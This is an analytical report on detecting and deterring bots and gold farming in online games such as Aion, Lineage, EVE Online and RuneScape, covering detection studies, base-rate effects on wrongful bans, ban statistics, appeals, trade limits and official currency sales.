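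### Combining many kinds of behaviour

Kang and colleagues, working with NCSOFT, compared bots and people on a much wider range of activities. Their 88 days of Aion logs from 2010 covered 49,739 characters, 7,702 of which the company had identified as bots. About 60 per cent of the bots harvested more than 5,000 items a day, while people hardly ever reached 1,000. Bots also stayed in hunting parties longer, with the average party lasting more than 4 hours 10 minutes for 80 per cent of bots and less than 2 hours 20 minutes for 80 per cent of people.

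Bots had a narrower social life as well. The researchers measured this with entropy, a standard measure of variety:

D = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₇ ln p₇)

where p₁ to p₇ are the shares of a character's social activity that went to parties, friendships, trade, private messages, mail, shops and guilds. A character that only trades scores 0, and one that divides its activity evenly between trade and mail scores 0.69. Bots averaged 0.43 and people 0.84.

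Kang and colleagues started with 114 such measures, kept the 62 most useful and tried four methods of classification. The best was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its results matched NCSOFT's ban list for 96.06 per cent of characters.

About 85 per cent of the characters were people, so a detector that labelled every character human would have been right about 85 per cent of the time without finding any bots. The random forest's precision was 95.6 per cent, but its recall was 74.2 per cent, meaning it missed about a quarter of the bots on the list.

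Such a detector is most likely to wrongly flag people who play like bots. In *Understand Watchdogs*, Park, Park and Kim (2020) trained a neural network on Aion data and then examined the people it had wrongly flagged. Many were heavy players who gained experience or gathered items at an unusual rate. When the researchers put these players in a separate category, false positives fell from 881 to 327 and accuracy rose from 90 to 96 per cent. They designed the category after studying the network's mistakes, so the gain might be smaller in a test on new players.

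*A Behavior Analysis-Based Game Bot Detection Approach Considering Various Play Styles* sorted players into killers, achievers, explorers and socialisers and trained a separate bot detector for each group. This worked better than a single detector for everyone, since behaviour that is strange for a socialiser may be normal for an achiever.

### Following the money

A bot's owner can change how it moves or fights, but a commercial farm still has to collect gold and pass it on. In *Show Me Your Account*, Park and colleagues therefore looked only at what Aion characters owned. They tracked nine quantities, including the number of items a character held, the cash it carried, the cash it kept in storage and the value of its mail.

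They cut each history into short windows and fed these to a recurrent neural network, a program that reads a sequence in order and retains information from earlier steps. Such a network can learn to distinguish a balance that climbs steadily and then drops to zero from one that falls when a player buys a horse. Over four weekly tests, it averaged 94.7 per cent accuracy, 92.2 per cent precision and 98.3 per cent recall.

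The network caught nearly every bot, but it also flagged some legitimate players. Its published scores imply that about half of the test data came from bots and that it wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of the data from legitimate players. Its real performance could be lower, because the researchers shuffled the data before dividing it into training and test sets. If windows from one character ended up in both, the network was tested partly on characters it had been trained on. Park and colleagues saw the network mainly as a way to list suspects, and they advised against banning anyone on the result of one method.

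Investigators can learn more from a seller's trading partners than from its bank balance. In *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2018) searched about 6 million Lineage trades for whole selling operations. They drew a network for each week, linking every pair of characters that traded. They then used a program to divide the network into communities whose members traded mostly with each other, and sorted these communities by shape.

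| Shape of community | Share of traders | Share of members banned for botting |
|---|---|---|
| One giant community | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| Large stars | 37.0% | 65.6% |
| Small stars | 33.4% | 23.0% |
| Chains | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| Isolated groups | 3.8% | 7.6% |

In a star, many characters trade with one or a few at the centre and hardly at all with each other. A farm forms a star when its hunters all deliver to a banker. The banker may never kill a monster, so a detector based on repetitive hunting could easily miss it. Banning the banker also damages the farm more than banning one hunter. The chains consisted mainly of shopkeepers who bought cheaply, resold at a profit and passed their goods along to one another.

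Lee and colleagues classified the stars and chains as sellers for real money and the giant community as their customers. They judged the isolated groups to be normal players and left their trades out of the estimate. To check this classification, they collected 14 months of listings from the two websites that dominated real-money trading in Korea. The weekly number of trades between supposed sellers and customers had a correlation of 0.47 with the number of listings. Other kinds of trade showed no such correlation.

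This supports the general picture but doesn't prove that any particular character sold gold. A correlation of 0.47 accounts for only about 22 per cent of the weekly variation. The stars and chains also contained 86 per cent of the traders, which is a very large share to call sellers, even on a server the researchers had chosen because illicit trade seemed busiest there. A guild whose members all give materials to one treasurer would form a small star too. The ban rate among the chains was almost the same as in the giant community of ordinary players. Either NCSOFT had overlooked these traders or they weren't using bots, and it's impossible to tell which from a list of bans for botting.

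### Groups that move or advance together

Recent systems detect bots by looking for accounts that behave alike. A single player with odd habits is hard to judge, but 20 characters that walk the same route at the same time are unlikely to be 20 independent people. These systems also don't need to be trained on known bots.

*A Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes BotTRep, a bot-detection system built at NCSOFT for the game Lineage W. It samples each character's position once a minute, up to 1,440 times a day. A neural network turns the day's path into a list of numbers, which serve as the path's coordinates in an abstract space. A second program then looks for groups of at least four paths that lie close together in that space and ignores the rest.

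Distances on the game's map would be misleading because characters can teleport. A bot that has just died and reappeared in a village may be far from its group, while a stranger who happens to walk past is right next to it. The network learns a more useful kind of distance from examples. In each one it sees two fragments of the same player's path and one fragment of somebody else's, and training reduces the quantity

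loss = max(0, d₁² − d₂² + β)

where d₁ is the distance between the two fragments from the same player, d₂ is the distance from the first of them to the stranger's, and β is a margin, set at 0.5. If d₁² is 0.4 and d₂² is 0.6, the loss is 0.3 and the network adjusts. Once d₂² exceeds d₁² by at least 0.5, the loss is zero. Places that the same players often visit one after another therefore end up close together, whatever the map shows.

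In a week of data from July 2023, BotTRep flagged 928 of 26,136 daily paths. Kim and colleagues had no list of known bots to compare them with, so they checked whether the accounts in each group shared internet addresses or devices. The score was the average number of unconnected owners per group, so a score of 1 would mean that every group appeared to have a single owner. BotTRep scored 1.0079, the result if one group out of 127 had two owners and the rest had one. Three neural networks of a more common design took far longer to train and scored between 1.8 and 3.0.

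This is good evidence that BotTRep finds accounts with a common owner, but weaker evidence that those accounts are bots, because a person can also control several characters by hand. The check also can't measure how many bots the system missed. With looser settings, the system flagged 4,109 paths and the score rose only to 1.14, so the number of flags depends heavily on the settings the operator chooses.

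BotTRep's first version needed eight powerful graphics processors and about eight and a half hours of training. A redesign that runs on ordinary processors has been in continuous use at a major game publisher since late 2024, according to *A CPU-Only Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs* (2026).

*Human-AI Collaborative Bot Detection in MMORPGs* (Son and Kim, 2025) applies the same approach to how fast characters advance. The NCSOFT system it describes records how many minutes a character takes to gain each level up to 50, then groups characters with nearly identical timings. People get distracted, explore or stop to sleep, so their timings should differ more than those of bots on an efficient route.

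The new element is a language model that reviews each group. The system sends the group's timings to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, along with written criteria for recognising a bot. The model compares the characters step by step and removes those that look human. A game master then sees a graph of the remaining characters and makes the final decision. Son and Kim also tried giving the model the raw records without grouping them first, but the results were unreliable.

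| Game | Daily flags before review | Daily flags after review | Owners per group before | Owners per group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92 | 50 | 2.66 | 1.80 |
| Second | 72 | 47 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| Third | 130 | 84 | 1.81 | 1.41 |

The review left staff with between a third and a half fewer accounts to check, but it is less clear whether it removed the right ones. The ownership score counts the unconnected owners in a group, so it would usually fall even if the model removed characters at random. Son and Kim could have tested this by removing the same number of characters at random and comparing the scores. Without known bots in the data, they also couldn't tell how many real bots the model had cleared.

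### The bots that nobody has caught

Kang and colleagues tested their detector against a list of accounts that NCSOFT had already banned. The list contains only bots that earlier methods had found, so a detector trained on it learns to recognise more bots of the same kind.

Suppose a game has 10,000 bots and the operator has banned 6,000 of them. A new detector flags 90 per cent of the banned bots but only 10 per cent of the other 4,000, which behave differently. Its recall is 90 per cent when measured against the ban list, but only 58 per cent across all 10,000 bots, because it has found 5,400 of the banned bots and 400 of the others.

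The error can also make a detector look worse than it is. If a detector flagged the 400 bots that nobody had caught before, they would count as false positives, because the list labels them as people. Kang and colleagues argued that most of their false positives were bots NCSOFT hadn't yet banned, and they found some that did behave like harvesting or party bots. But anyone whose detector's results differ from the list can make the same argument, and it is unreliable without an independent check because heavy players behave much like bots.

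Ban lists also contain innocent people. Park and colleagues report in their study of heavy players that NCSOFT kept correcting its Aion labels after players contacted customer service. Their data apparently covers the same 88 days as Kang and colleagues' data and includes almost as many characters (49,530), but only 6,213 are labeled as bots, compared with 7,702 in the other study. Neither study explains the difference. If the smaller data set is part of the larger one, at least 1,280 characters must have lost the label "bot", about one in six of those originally labeled.

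The invisible game masters in the 2016 self-similarity study avoided much of this problem by watching a random sample of characters, which could include bots no detector had caught. This method is slow, so the study had only 1,199 labelled characters. Human inspectors also labelled the characters in the financial study, but they looked only at those that already seemed suspicious.

Another way to estimate the missing bots comes from the study of wildlife, and Lee and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to use it on gold farmers. Two separate methods search the same game, and the estimate is

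N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of bots that each method finds, and m is the number that both find. If one finds 600, the other finds 500 and they share 300, the game has about 1,000 bots, of which the two methods together have missed 200. The formula assumes that a bot which one method finds is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. If both methods mainly catch the same careless bots, m will be too large and the estimate too low.

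The published evidence is also old and narrow. The combined-behaviour and financial studies, and apparently the study of heavy players, all used Aion logs from the spring and summer of 2010. Their good results show that bots were easy to tell from most players in one game in one year.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even with perfect labels, an accurate test can flag more people than bots when bots are a small share of accounts. In a game with 1,000,000 accounts, 2 per cent of them bots, a test that is right 96 per cent of the time about both bots and people would flag 19,200 of the 20,000 bots. It would also flag 39,200 of the 980,000 people. Only 33 per cent of the 58,400 flagged accounts would be bots.

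In general,

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of accounts that are bots, r is the recall, and f is the share of people the test wrongly flags. When bots are rare, 1 − b is close to 1, so precision depends mainly on f. An operator that wants few wrongful bans should therefore care less about overall accuracy than about how often a detector flags people, a rate that Jagex has reported for its RuneScape bans.

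The two Aion studies show how large the difference can be. Bots made up about 15 per cent of one data set and about half of the other. Their published scores imply the following results in a game where 2 per cent of accounts are bots, if the error rates stay the same:

| Detector | Bots flagged | People wrongly flagged | Precision in its own test | Precision with 2% bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 96% | 4% | – | 33% |
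| Combined behaviour (Kang and colleagues) | 74% | about 0.6% | 96% | about 72% |
| Financial histories (Park and colleagues) | 98% | about 9% | 92% | about 18% |

The financial detector has much higher recall than Kang and colleagues' detector, which misses a quarter of the bots. But if an operator banned every account the financial detector flagged, more than four out of five bans would hit legitimate players. Kang and colleagues' detector would be a safer basis for bans, though more than a quarter of its flags would be wrong.

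### A second signal and an appeal

An operator can reduce these errors by waiting for a second sign before it acts. In the example, the first test flagged 19,200 bots and 39,200 people. A second, independent test that is also right 96 per cent of the time would flag 18,432 of those bots and 1,568 of those people. Precision would rise from 33 to 92 per cent, and the operator would miss only 768 of the bots that the first test caught.

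This works only if the tests make different mistakes. If the first looks at hours played and the second at items gathered, a heavy player may well fail both. Suppose half of the 39,200 people fail the second test because of such habits. The operator would then flag 19,600 people along with the 18,432 bots, and precision would be 48 per cent. A signal from outside the game is more likely to be independent. NCSOFT's 2016 system checked whether a suspect shared an internet address with known bots or had a poor payment history. Such a check can also flag honest players, since people in an internet café share an address and some players never pay.

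Appeals correct mistakes after the ban. Suppose 80 per cent of wrongly banned players appeal and staff reinstate 90 per cent of them. Suppose also that the owners of 30 per cent of the banned bots appeal, and staff are fooled by one in ten. The results for the same million accounts would be:

| Procedure | Bots still banned | People still banned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 19,200 | 39,200 | 33% |
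| One test, then appeals | 18,624 | 10,976 | 63% |
| Two independent tests | 18,432 | 1,568 | 92% |
| Two independent tests, then appeals | 17,879 | 439 | 98% |

Appeals alone don't adequately make up for a bad test. Staff would have to read about 37,000 of them, compared with fewer than 7,000 after two tests, and 28,000 innocent players would lose access to their accounts until their appeals were read. Another 11,000 would stay banned because they never appealed or because staff wrongly rejected their appeals. If the operator used its ban list to train the next detector, those 11,000 people would be labelled as bots in the training data.

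The same staff could instead review accounts before banning them. That would spare innocent players the wait, but staff would have to examine every flagged account, including bots whose owners would never have appealed. Kim and colleagues chose to review before banning in BotTRep, partly to avoid lawsuits.

### Detection as bots change

Detectors lose accuracy with age. Games add new places and rewards, players change their habits, and bot makers respond to bans. Lee and colleagues' 2016 system watches for such shifts by recalculating every account's bot probability at regular intervals and measuring how closely the new probabilities match the previous ones. It smooths the result with a moving average:

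zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

where xₜ is the latest correlation, zₜ is the new average, and λ sets how much weight the latest value gets. For Lineage λ was 0.15. If the average stood at 0.98 and the latest correlation fell to 0.60, the new average would be about 0.92. When the average moves outside its normal range, the system retrains the model, and it alerts staff if the new version scores an AUC below 0.9. Retraining still requires fresh examples of bots and people, so somebody has to keep watching characters and labelling them.

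A detector can reduce the harm from bots even when they adapt to it. Lee and colleagues found that more repetitive accounts tended to earn more gold, so a farm that gives up its regular routine probably earns less, which lowers q in the profit equation used earlier. Nobody has measured this loss, and it may be smaller for an AI agent, which can vary its actions without following a fixed script.

Operators have a reason to keep their detection methods secret, because a bot maker who knows the rule can work around it. Park and colleagues considered it an advantage that outsiders can't easily work out how the neural network in their financial detector reaches its decisions. But the operator's staff can't easily work this out either, and a banned player who asks why deserves more of an explanation than a probability. BotTRep's designers used only movement data and drew it as a coloured chart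 with a row for each character, so that a game master can see which characters travel together and check the evidence again if the owner of one complains.

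## Whether bans reduce botting

A farm expects to lose accounts and buys new ones, so a ban hurts it only if the bot hasn't yet earned back the price of its account. The bot breaks even when

v × T = A

where v is the value of what it delivers in an hour after running costs, T is the average number of hours before the operator bans it, and A is the cost of a replacement account. As long as v × T is larger than A, the farm will keep buying accounts, however many it loses.

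In a hypothetical case, an account costs 8 dollars and its bot earns 20 cents an hour, so it needs 40 hours to break even. If the game's operator bans accounts after an average of 30 hours, the farm loses an average of 2 dollars per account and should stop.

But bans also make the bots' goods scarcer. Suppose this raises their price by 60 per cent. Leaving running costs aside, the bot now earns 32 cents an hour and needs only 25 hours to break even, so one that lasts 30 hours makes a profit of $1.60. Farms will return and push the price down until it is about a third above its old level, where a bot that lasts 30 hours breaks even. In this example, the bans reduce botting but don't end it, and the reduction lasts only as long as the operator keeps banning new bots as quickly as before.

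Cheap accounts make it much harder for a game's operator to deter botting with bans. A bot that nets 20 cents an hour would break even in half an hour on a free account that takes 10 cents' worth of work to set up.

### The mass bans of 2009 and 2011

CCP prepared for its first mass ban in EVE Online by giving players a lawful way to buy in-game currency, the PLEX token. In March 2009 it tested its methods by banning about 3,000 accounts. On 22 June it banned slightly more than 6,200 paying accounts, about 2 per cent of active accounts. *Unholy Rage*, by the CCP game master GM Grimmi (2009), reports that the processing load per user fell by 30 per cent. Asteroids that bots had been stripping grew to full size, and ordinary players began mining them.

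The price of one implant, an item that improves a character's abilities, nearly doubled. It fell again when some farm accounts returned from temporary bans and sold the implants they had stored. CCP then banned those accounts permanently. Most other prices hardly moved, and the number and value of daily trades fell by only about 10 per cent. CCP's economist, Dr.EyjoG, thought the market had adjusted quickly to the shock (*So what did happen to the tritanium price?*, 2009).

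*Happy Rage Against Bots Day* (2012), a retrospective by the blogger Nosy Gamer, includes a figure that CCP left out. The average number of accounts online fell 13.8 per cent, from 31,707 the day before the ban to 27,333 nine days later. If the bans caused the whole drop, the banned accounts must have been online for an average of about 17 hours a day. These 2 per cent of accounts would then have made up nearly one in seven of those online.

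CCP kept banning accounts, reaching more than 18,000 by November, according to Engadget's *EVE's Quarterly Economic Newsletter focuses on impact of anti-RMT operation* (2009), and over 30,000 by the end of the operation. Many of these accounts belonged to repeat offenders. A year and a half after the first wave, GM Grimmi wrote in *Raging on* (2010) that CCP was still banning hundreds of accounts a week and had "by no means stamped out" real-money trading. GM Grimmi also reported growing use of PLEX and progress against spam and account theft. But players were complaining about bots again, and Nosy Gamer judged the operation a failure if its goal was to eliminate bots.

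In October 2011, Mark Gerhard, chief executive of RuneScape's developer Jagex, wrote in *Bot-Busting and Bonuses For All* that the company had recently banned over 1.5 million botting and gold-farming accounts. Bots were still overrunning the servers. According to Engadget's *RuneScape* (2012), developers would spend days on a change to stop them, and bot makers would get around it within hours.

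On 25 October Jagex released an update called the ClusterFlutterer, which targeted the bots' software as well as their accounts. Patent Arcade's *Jagex Wins Court Case Against Bot Developers* describes its method as code obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that outsiders can't easily work out its parts. The update disabled "reflection" bots, which read information directly from the running game and made up most of the bots in RuneScape. In the break-even equation, it reduced v to zero for all of them at once. New accounts didn't help a farm until somebody wrote it a new bot.

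PC Gamer's *Runescape bot nuking event bans 1.5 million bots in one day* lists the figures that Jagex presented to players that week. Jagex banned 1.5 million accounts in one day and 7.7 million within the week, a total that Guinness World Records' *Most bots banned in a week* recognised. Player activity fell by 60 per cent, though this may partly reflect people who left because of lag, which Jagex admitted the update had caused. New accounts from China and Korea fell from 173,000 a week to 953. This is better evidence that botting fell than the number of bans, because farms that still expected to make money would have opened more accounts to replace the ones they lost.

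About a tenth of the accounts banned that day were paid, and Engadget reported that losing them cost Jagex $750,000 a month. Daniel Clough, the vice-president in charge of the game, said in Engadget's *Free for All* (2011) that players could again make money in ways that bots had spoiled. He believed botting would "not return in its current form".

Botting did change form, and some of the remaining bots were screen scrapers, which work from the image on the screen and so don't need to read the game's code. Jagex was soon working on ways to remove them and on a successor to the ClusterFlutterer. It had also won a two-year lawsuit that forced Impulse Software, the maker of a RuneScape bot, to hand over its code and its customers' details. According to the RuneScape Wiki, Jagex was introducing another detection system, Botwatch, by September 2012, eleven months after the update. Jagex's later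 notice *The War against Bots Continues* announced a ban of 20,000 paying gold-farming accounts in one night, so farms had evidently found it worth paying for accounts again.

### Old School RuneScape since 2023

Old School RuneScape has had the longest ban campaign with published figures. Jagex has released them irregularly:

| Period | Bans reported | Approximate bans per week |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | 237,923 | 54,000 |
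| February 2018 | 293,310 | 73,000 |
| 2023 (may include other Jagex games) | over 6.9 million | 133,000 |
| Early 2024 | – | 67,000 |
| 2025 | 4.29 million | 85,000 |
| 2026, to early June | over 6.2 million | 285,000 |

The weekly rate in early 2024 was about the same as six years earlier. Jagex admitted at the time, in the post that RuneScape Guides preserves, that "as fast as we ban them, new bots are made". In spring 2025, Jagex's *Player Support is Changing* (2025) reported that detections were up 23 per cent on the year before and announced that the anti-cheating team would focus mainly on real-money trading. The company thought eliminating the trade was unrealistic but promised players a noticeable reduction.

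In September, Jagex made its penalties for people who buy gold "significantly harsher" (*Player Support Roadmap*, 2025) to reduce demand and make botting less valuable. In December, it added a new model for detecting sellers. Over the year, it banned 139,000 Old School RuneScape accounts for real-money trading and removed 26.8 trillion coins from the game.

That is about 6.2 million coins for each banned account, worth roughly 3 pounds at the price of a Bond. Some of the coins probably came from traders' accounts, so the average bot held less. In early 2024 Jagex was removing 900 billion coins and 67,000 accounts a week, or about 13.4 million coins per account. The average may have halved because Jagex now catches bots sooner, which would be an improvement. But it would also fall if farms moved their coins to other characters more often, or if more of the banned accounts were new and had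 earned very little.

Punishing buyers has an advantage over banning bots because having fewer buyers lowers the price of gold, while having fewer bots raises it and makes the remaining bots more profitable. Suppose a player would pay 15 dollars for some gold if it carried no risk. A 10 per cent chance of losing an account the player values at 50 dollars adds an expected cost of 5 dollars, so the player will pay only 10 dollars. If every buyer reacted this way, the price would fall by a third, and the bot with the 8-dollar account would need 60 hours to break even instead of 40. Buyers are also easier to deter than farms because they have spent years on their accounts.

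Other operators punish buyers too. CCP takes back the ISK that players have bought, often leaving them with a negative balance. *Engaging in RMT is not worth putting your account at risk* (Williams and Whitelock, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Blizzard threatened gold buyers in World of Warcraft: Forever with penalties up to permanent bans. None of these companies has published figures that separate the effect of penalizing buyers from that of banning bots and sellers.

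### Prices after the bots left

By June 2026 players were finding that places once full of bots were empty. Noorali quotes SirPugger, a YouTuber who investigates bot farms, who searched one such place and "did not find a single bot". The areas where bots had hunted green dragons and black chinchompas (small animals that players use as weapons) were also quiet. Prices of heavily botted goods had reportedly risen by 40 to 90 per cent.

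Noorali does not list the goods or give starting dates for those price rises, and the figures may come from a YouTuber who follows the market. If they are right, they suggest a large drop in supply. If players kept spending the same total amount on a good, a 40 per cent price rise would mean they bought 29 per cent less of it, and a 90 per cent rise would mean they bought 47 per cent less. The bots' output may have fallen by more than total supply did, because some people start gathering a good when its price rises, as miners did in EVE Online.

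The same rises make botting more tempting. For the invented 8-dollar account, a 40 per cent rise cuts the break-even time from 40 hours to about 29, and a 90 per cent rise cuts it to 21. After the 90 per cent rise, Jagex would have to ban bots in about half the time to leave farms no better off than before.

Price histories on the RuneScape Wiki would allow a proper check. An analyst could choose 20 goods that bots were known to gather and 20 similar goods that they weren't, then compare how the two groups' prices changed after January 2026. If prices rose by 60 per cent in the first group and 10 per cent in the second, the difference of 50 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the bans' effect on prices. The second group is needed because game updates and changes in the money supply also move prices. The analyst would have to choose the goods before looking at their prices, since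 in any large market some goods will have risen by 90 per cent.

Little has been reported about the months since June. According to Noorali, some farms had switched to other methods, and others were inactive, holding large reserves of accounts until enforcement eased. Basic spam bots were still working in the free areas. In September, speculators were hoarding Robin Hood hats in the scheme that GamesRadar+ covered, so bans can't explain every price rise later in the year. Five months of empty hunting grounds is a good result, but RuneScape in 2011 and EVE Online in 2009 also looked much better at first.

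### Mistaken bans and appeals

Jagex puts its rate of mistaken bans at "less than 1%" but does not make clear whether that is a share of all bans or of appeals. One per cent of Old School bans in 2025 would be about 43,000 accounts. But Jagex gives the figure while discussing appeals, so it may mean a share of those, and 1 per cent of the 89,000 appeals it processed between September and December would be 890.

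Jagex's earlier figures are also hard to interpret. In 2024 it reported that it overturned about 0.36 per cent of all bans on appeal, which would be about 240 a week at 67,000 bans a week. Yet it counted only 38 incorrectly banned accounts so far that year. Hijacking probably explains most of the difference. If a thief runs a bot on a stolen account, Jagex usually lifts the ban once the owner recovers the account, but it still considers the ban to have been correct.

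The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies to report on how they moderate users, and Jagex's report for the year to February 2025 gives much larger numbers. The company granted 70,453 appeals and denied 174,779, so 28.7 per cent succeeded. These figures cover every penalty players can appeal, including chat bans. Jagex again attributes the successful appeals to hijacking and says its accuracy is "above 95%" when it disregards who controlled the account. A ban for a hijacker's botting still affects the owner in the same way as any other mistaken ban.

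Appeals can reveal a mistaken ban only if the player appeals, and Jagex doesn't allow appeals against every ban. It excludes some very obvious bots, accounts it has linked to earlier serious offenders, and cases where an appeal would expose its detection methods. Since September 2025, players have been able to ask staff to review most other bans twice. That should correct more mistakes, but Jagex is still checking its own decisions.

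Mistakes also tend to come in batches, so a low average error rate doesn't rule out days with many wrongful bans. On 27 September 2012, nine days after the update that introduced Botwatch's first code, a fault led it to ban thousands of innocent players, who had no right of appeal. In another case, which a Jagex employee described in DevTrackers' *An update on recent bans*, the company checked a large group of banned accounts and found innocent players among them. It unbanned the whole group after about eight hours, although it believed that most of them were bots.

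Jagex's staff already check a random selection of bans every day. If reviewers didn't know why the detector had flagged each account, and Jagex published the share of bans they rejected, this would give a better estimate of how often bans are mistaken, because it wouldn't depend on who chose to appeal.

### Casino bots

In 2026 gold sellers in World of Warcraft Classic found a way to get gold without much farming. They place characters with names like "Gäsínö" in the main cities and invite passers-by to gamble for thousands of gold. The house always wins, and the sellers can then sell the victims' gold for real money. PC Games' *WoW* (2026) reports that real people run these characters, which players call casino bots, and message players individually to persuade them to bet. A detector that looks for repetitive play might therefore miss them.

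Players can't attack characters on their own side, so they began killing the casino characters indirectly, by summoning demons or leading monsters into the city. The owners responded by paying Blizzard for boosts that raise a new character to level 58, which makes it harder to kill. According to Mein-MMO's *In WoW Classic there is a massacre*, some also had dozens of accounts report an attacker at once, which can trigger a temporary automatic ban by Blizzard on a player who was fighting the scam.

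A boost raises A, the cost of replacing an account. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a boost costs 40 dollars. A bot that earns 20 cents an hour would need 200 hours to pay for it, but a casino that takes in 4 dollars an hour would need only 10. An entry cost high enough to make a mining bot unprofitable may therefore have little effect on a scammer. Owners are buying boosts, which suggests they expect their accounts to last long enough to recover the money. Blizzard also earns something from every replacement, which gives it a small reason to prefer a high entry cost to quick bans.

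In PC Gamer's *WoW Classic players are in an arms race against annoying RMT casinos*, the producer Tom Ellis says Blizzard wants to remove the casino characters much sooner "so the activity is less lucrative". This would reduce T, which is the right target because a casino that lasts two hours would lose money even at 4 dollars an hour. If Blizzard counted only farming bots, it would miss this harm, because the casinos take gold from other players without gathering anything.

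### What a ban count measures

If the number of bots is steady, three quantities are linked by

N = B × T

where N is the number of bots active at a time, B is the number of bans per week, and T is now the average life of a bot in weeks. Old School RuneScape's figures for 2025 and 2026 show how little B alone reveals. If bots lasted a week in 2025, when Jagex banned about 85,000 accounts a week, there were about 85,000 of them at a time. If they lasted one day in 2026, when it banned 285,000 a week, there were about 41,000. Bans would have more than tripled while the number of bots halved. But if bots still lasted a week in 2026, their number would have more than tripled too.

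The number of bans also depends on which ones the operator counts. CCP's *Monthly Ban Report* (2026) explains that when CCP catches one account botting, it bans every account that player owns. Some of the 3,165 accounts it banned for botting in June 2026 had therefore never run a bot. Farms also automatically create hundreds or thousands of EVE Online accounts in a short time, and CCP suspends most of them before anyone can log in. These bans may be very effective, since the bots never earn anything, but adding them to the total would make the game look full of bots.

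Some bans also set a bot farm back more than others. Of the 67,000 accounts that Jagex banned each week in early 2024, about 2,800 had been botting popular boss fights. These fights require a well-trained character, so losing one of these accounts probably hurts a farm far more than losing a new one.

A better measure is the share of characters online that are bots. An operator could have staff watch 1,000 randomly chosen characters every month, at all hours, as NCSOFT's invisible game masters did when they labelled accounts for research. If 140 were bots in January and 40 in June, the share would have fallen from 14 per cent to 4, with a margin of error of about 1 to 2 points. Staff would miss some bots, but the trend would still be informative if they used the same method each month and the bots didn't get better at passing for people. The operator should also record how long banned accounts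 lasted and how much gold they passed on, which would show whether new bots were still breaking even. It would need to keep sampling for at least 18 months, the time it took EVE Online's players to start complaining again.

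## Whether trade rules and official currency sales work better than bans

A gold farm has to produce gold, deliver it and find buyers. Bans mainly interrupt production. Game operators have also restricted trade to obstruct delivery, and sold currency officially to win over the farms' customers. Jagex has done both in RuneScape and has published figures and judgements on each, usually while defending a policy it had just adopted.

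### RuneScape's trade limit

In late 2007 Jagex tried to stop sellers from delivering what they sold. Its *Trade and Drop Changes* limited the value a player could gain or lose through trade to 3,000 coins every 15 minutes. Two players could still swap an item worth 15,000 coins for one worth 17,000, but not a valuable party hat for a bucket. The limit applied immediately to certain accounts, mostly new ones, because sellers were using new accounts to replace banned ones. Everyone else received only warnings until January 2008, which gave them time to return borrowed items.

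Jagex also closed the obvious ways around the limit. A seller could drop coins on the ground for the buyer, so Jagex made dropped goods worth 3,000 coins or more invisible to other players. A seller could also let the buyer kill their character and take its possessions, so Jagex hid dead characters' belongings from other players. Engadget's *RuneScape's wilderness PvP and free trade have returned* (2011) recounts that Jagex also ended fighting between players in the Wilderness, an area where the winner kept the loser's goods.

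In mid-2008, Heeks priced an order of 5 million coins at about 20 dollars. Under the limit of 3,000 coins every 15 minutes, delivery would take 417 hours, or more than 17 days without a break. Extra sellers wouldn't speed it up, because the limit also applied to the buyer's gains. Yet gold still had a dollar price six months after the limit took effect, so some sellers had presumably found another method, perhaps selling the password to an account that already held the coins.

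When the trade limit took full effect, Jagex raised it to as much as 30,000 coins for paying members who had completed many quests. In *Trade margin increase*, Mod Mark later announced a maximum of 60,000 for members and 5,000 for accounts that had done hardly any quests. A buyer with the 60,000 limit could then receive 5 million coins in about 21 hours, but a farm would need 12 new accounts delivering at once to supply them that fast.

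The limit still prevented players from giving a friend an expensive sword or risking a fortune in a fight. Jagex offered substitutes, including a system for helping others train, shared loot for groups and gravestones that protected a dead character's goods. In *A Word About Our Updates*, it conceded that the change would be "tough for law-abiding players" and said the company would not gain money or members. It also reported a "dramatic reduction" in real-world traders but gave no number. At that point, the limit applied only to certain accounts.

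Mark Gerhard, then Jagex's chief executive, later wrote in *Mod MMG on RuneScape Micro-Payments* that Jagex had lost "millions of players" and tens of millions of dollars because of measures against bots and gold farming. Those figures cover other measures besides the trade limit, and some of the lost players were probably bots with paid subscriptions.

In December 2010 Jagex asked players whether to bring back free trade and the old Wilderness. According to the RuneScape Wiki, 1,234,658 people voted in the final referendum and 91 per cent said yes. They had to vote on both changes together, so we can't tell how many wanted free trade alone. Players could again give gifts and trade at any price from 1 February 2011, according to Jagex's *The Wilderness and Free Trade Return!*.

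By October bots were overrunning the game. Daniel Clough, the vice-president in charge of RuneScape, wrote in *Update on our ongoing battle against bots* that botting was the "inevitable" result of restoring free trade. But another Jagex employee, Mod Jacmob, called the 2007 restrictions "an ineffective remedy" in *Bonds - Dev Blog* (2013).

Clough made his statement to explain why the game was full of bots, and Jacmob made his to promote Bonds, the official currency sale that Jagex was introducing. Clough's account fits the timing better, because removing a rule that had no effect on botting would not have caused a surge. But better bot software could also have contributed to the surge, and neither man published figures for illicit gold sales before and after the change.

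In November 2011 Jagex brought trade limits back for new free accounts only, and predicted that they would make farming on these accounts a hundred times less effective. This was a better compromise because established players kept free trade and newcomers have little to give away, while a farm that relies on disposable accounts has to empty them constantly.

Jagex later removed the Duel Arena, a popular route for delivering gold. Two players staked goods on a fight there, so a seller could deliver gold by betting it and losing on purpose. According to PC Invasion, 38 per cent of Jagex's bans for real-world trading arose in the arena. Its removal also affected players who simply liked to gamble on fights. Some sellers would presumably switch to another route, so illicit trade should fall by less than 38 per cent.

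### What happened after official sales began

Jagex introduced Bonds in September 2013 to give players a lawful way to buy gold. Mod Jacmob wrote that the company had already removed over 90 per cent of bots in three months, yet gold farmers were still selling around 170 billion coins a day. More than 40 per cent of active players had bought illicit gold at some point, and Jagex didn't want to ban that many customers.

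One week after launch, Jagex reported that the wealth farmers brought into the game had fallen by 81 per cent, the number of real-world trades by 61 per cent and the value traded by 63 per cent. But during launch week Jagex had also deployed a better tool for analysing trades, and it had just banned tens of thousands of accounts for using unauthorised programs. The figures therefore reflect the combined effect of the launch, the new tool and the bans.

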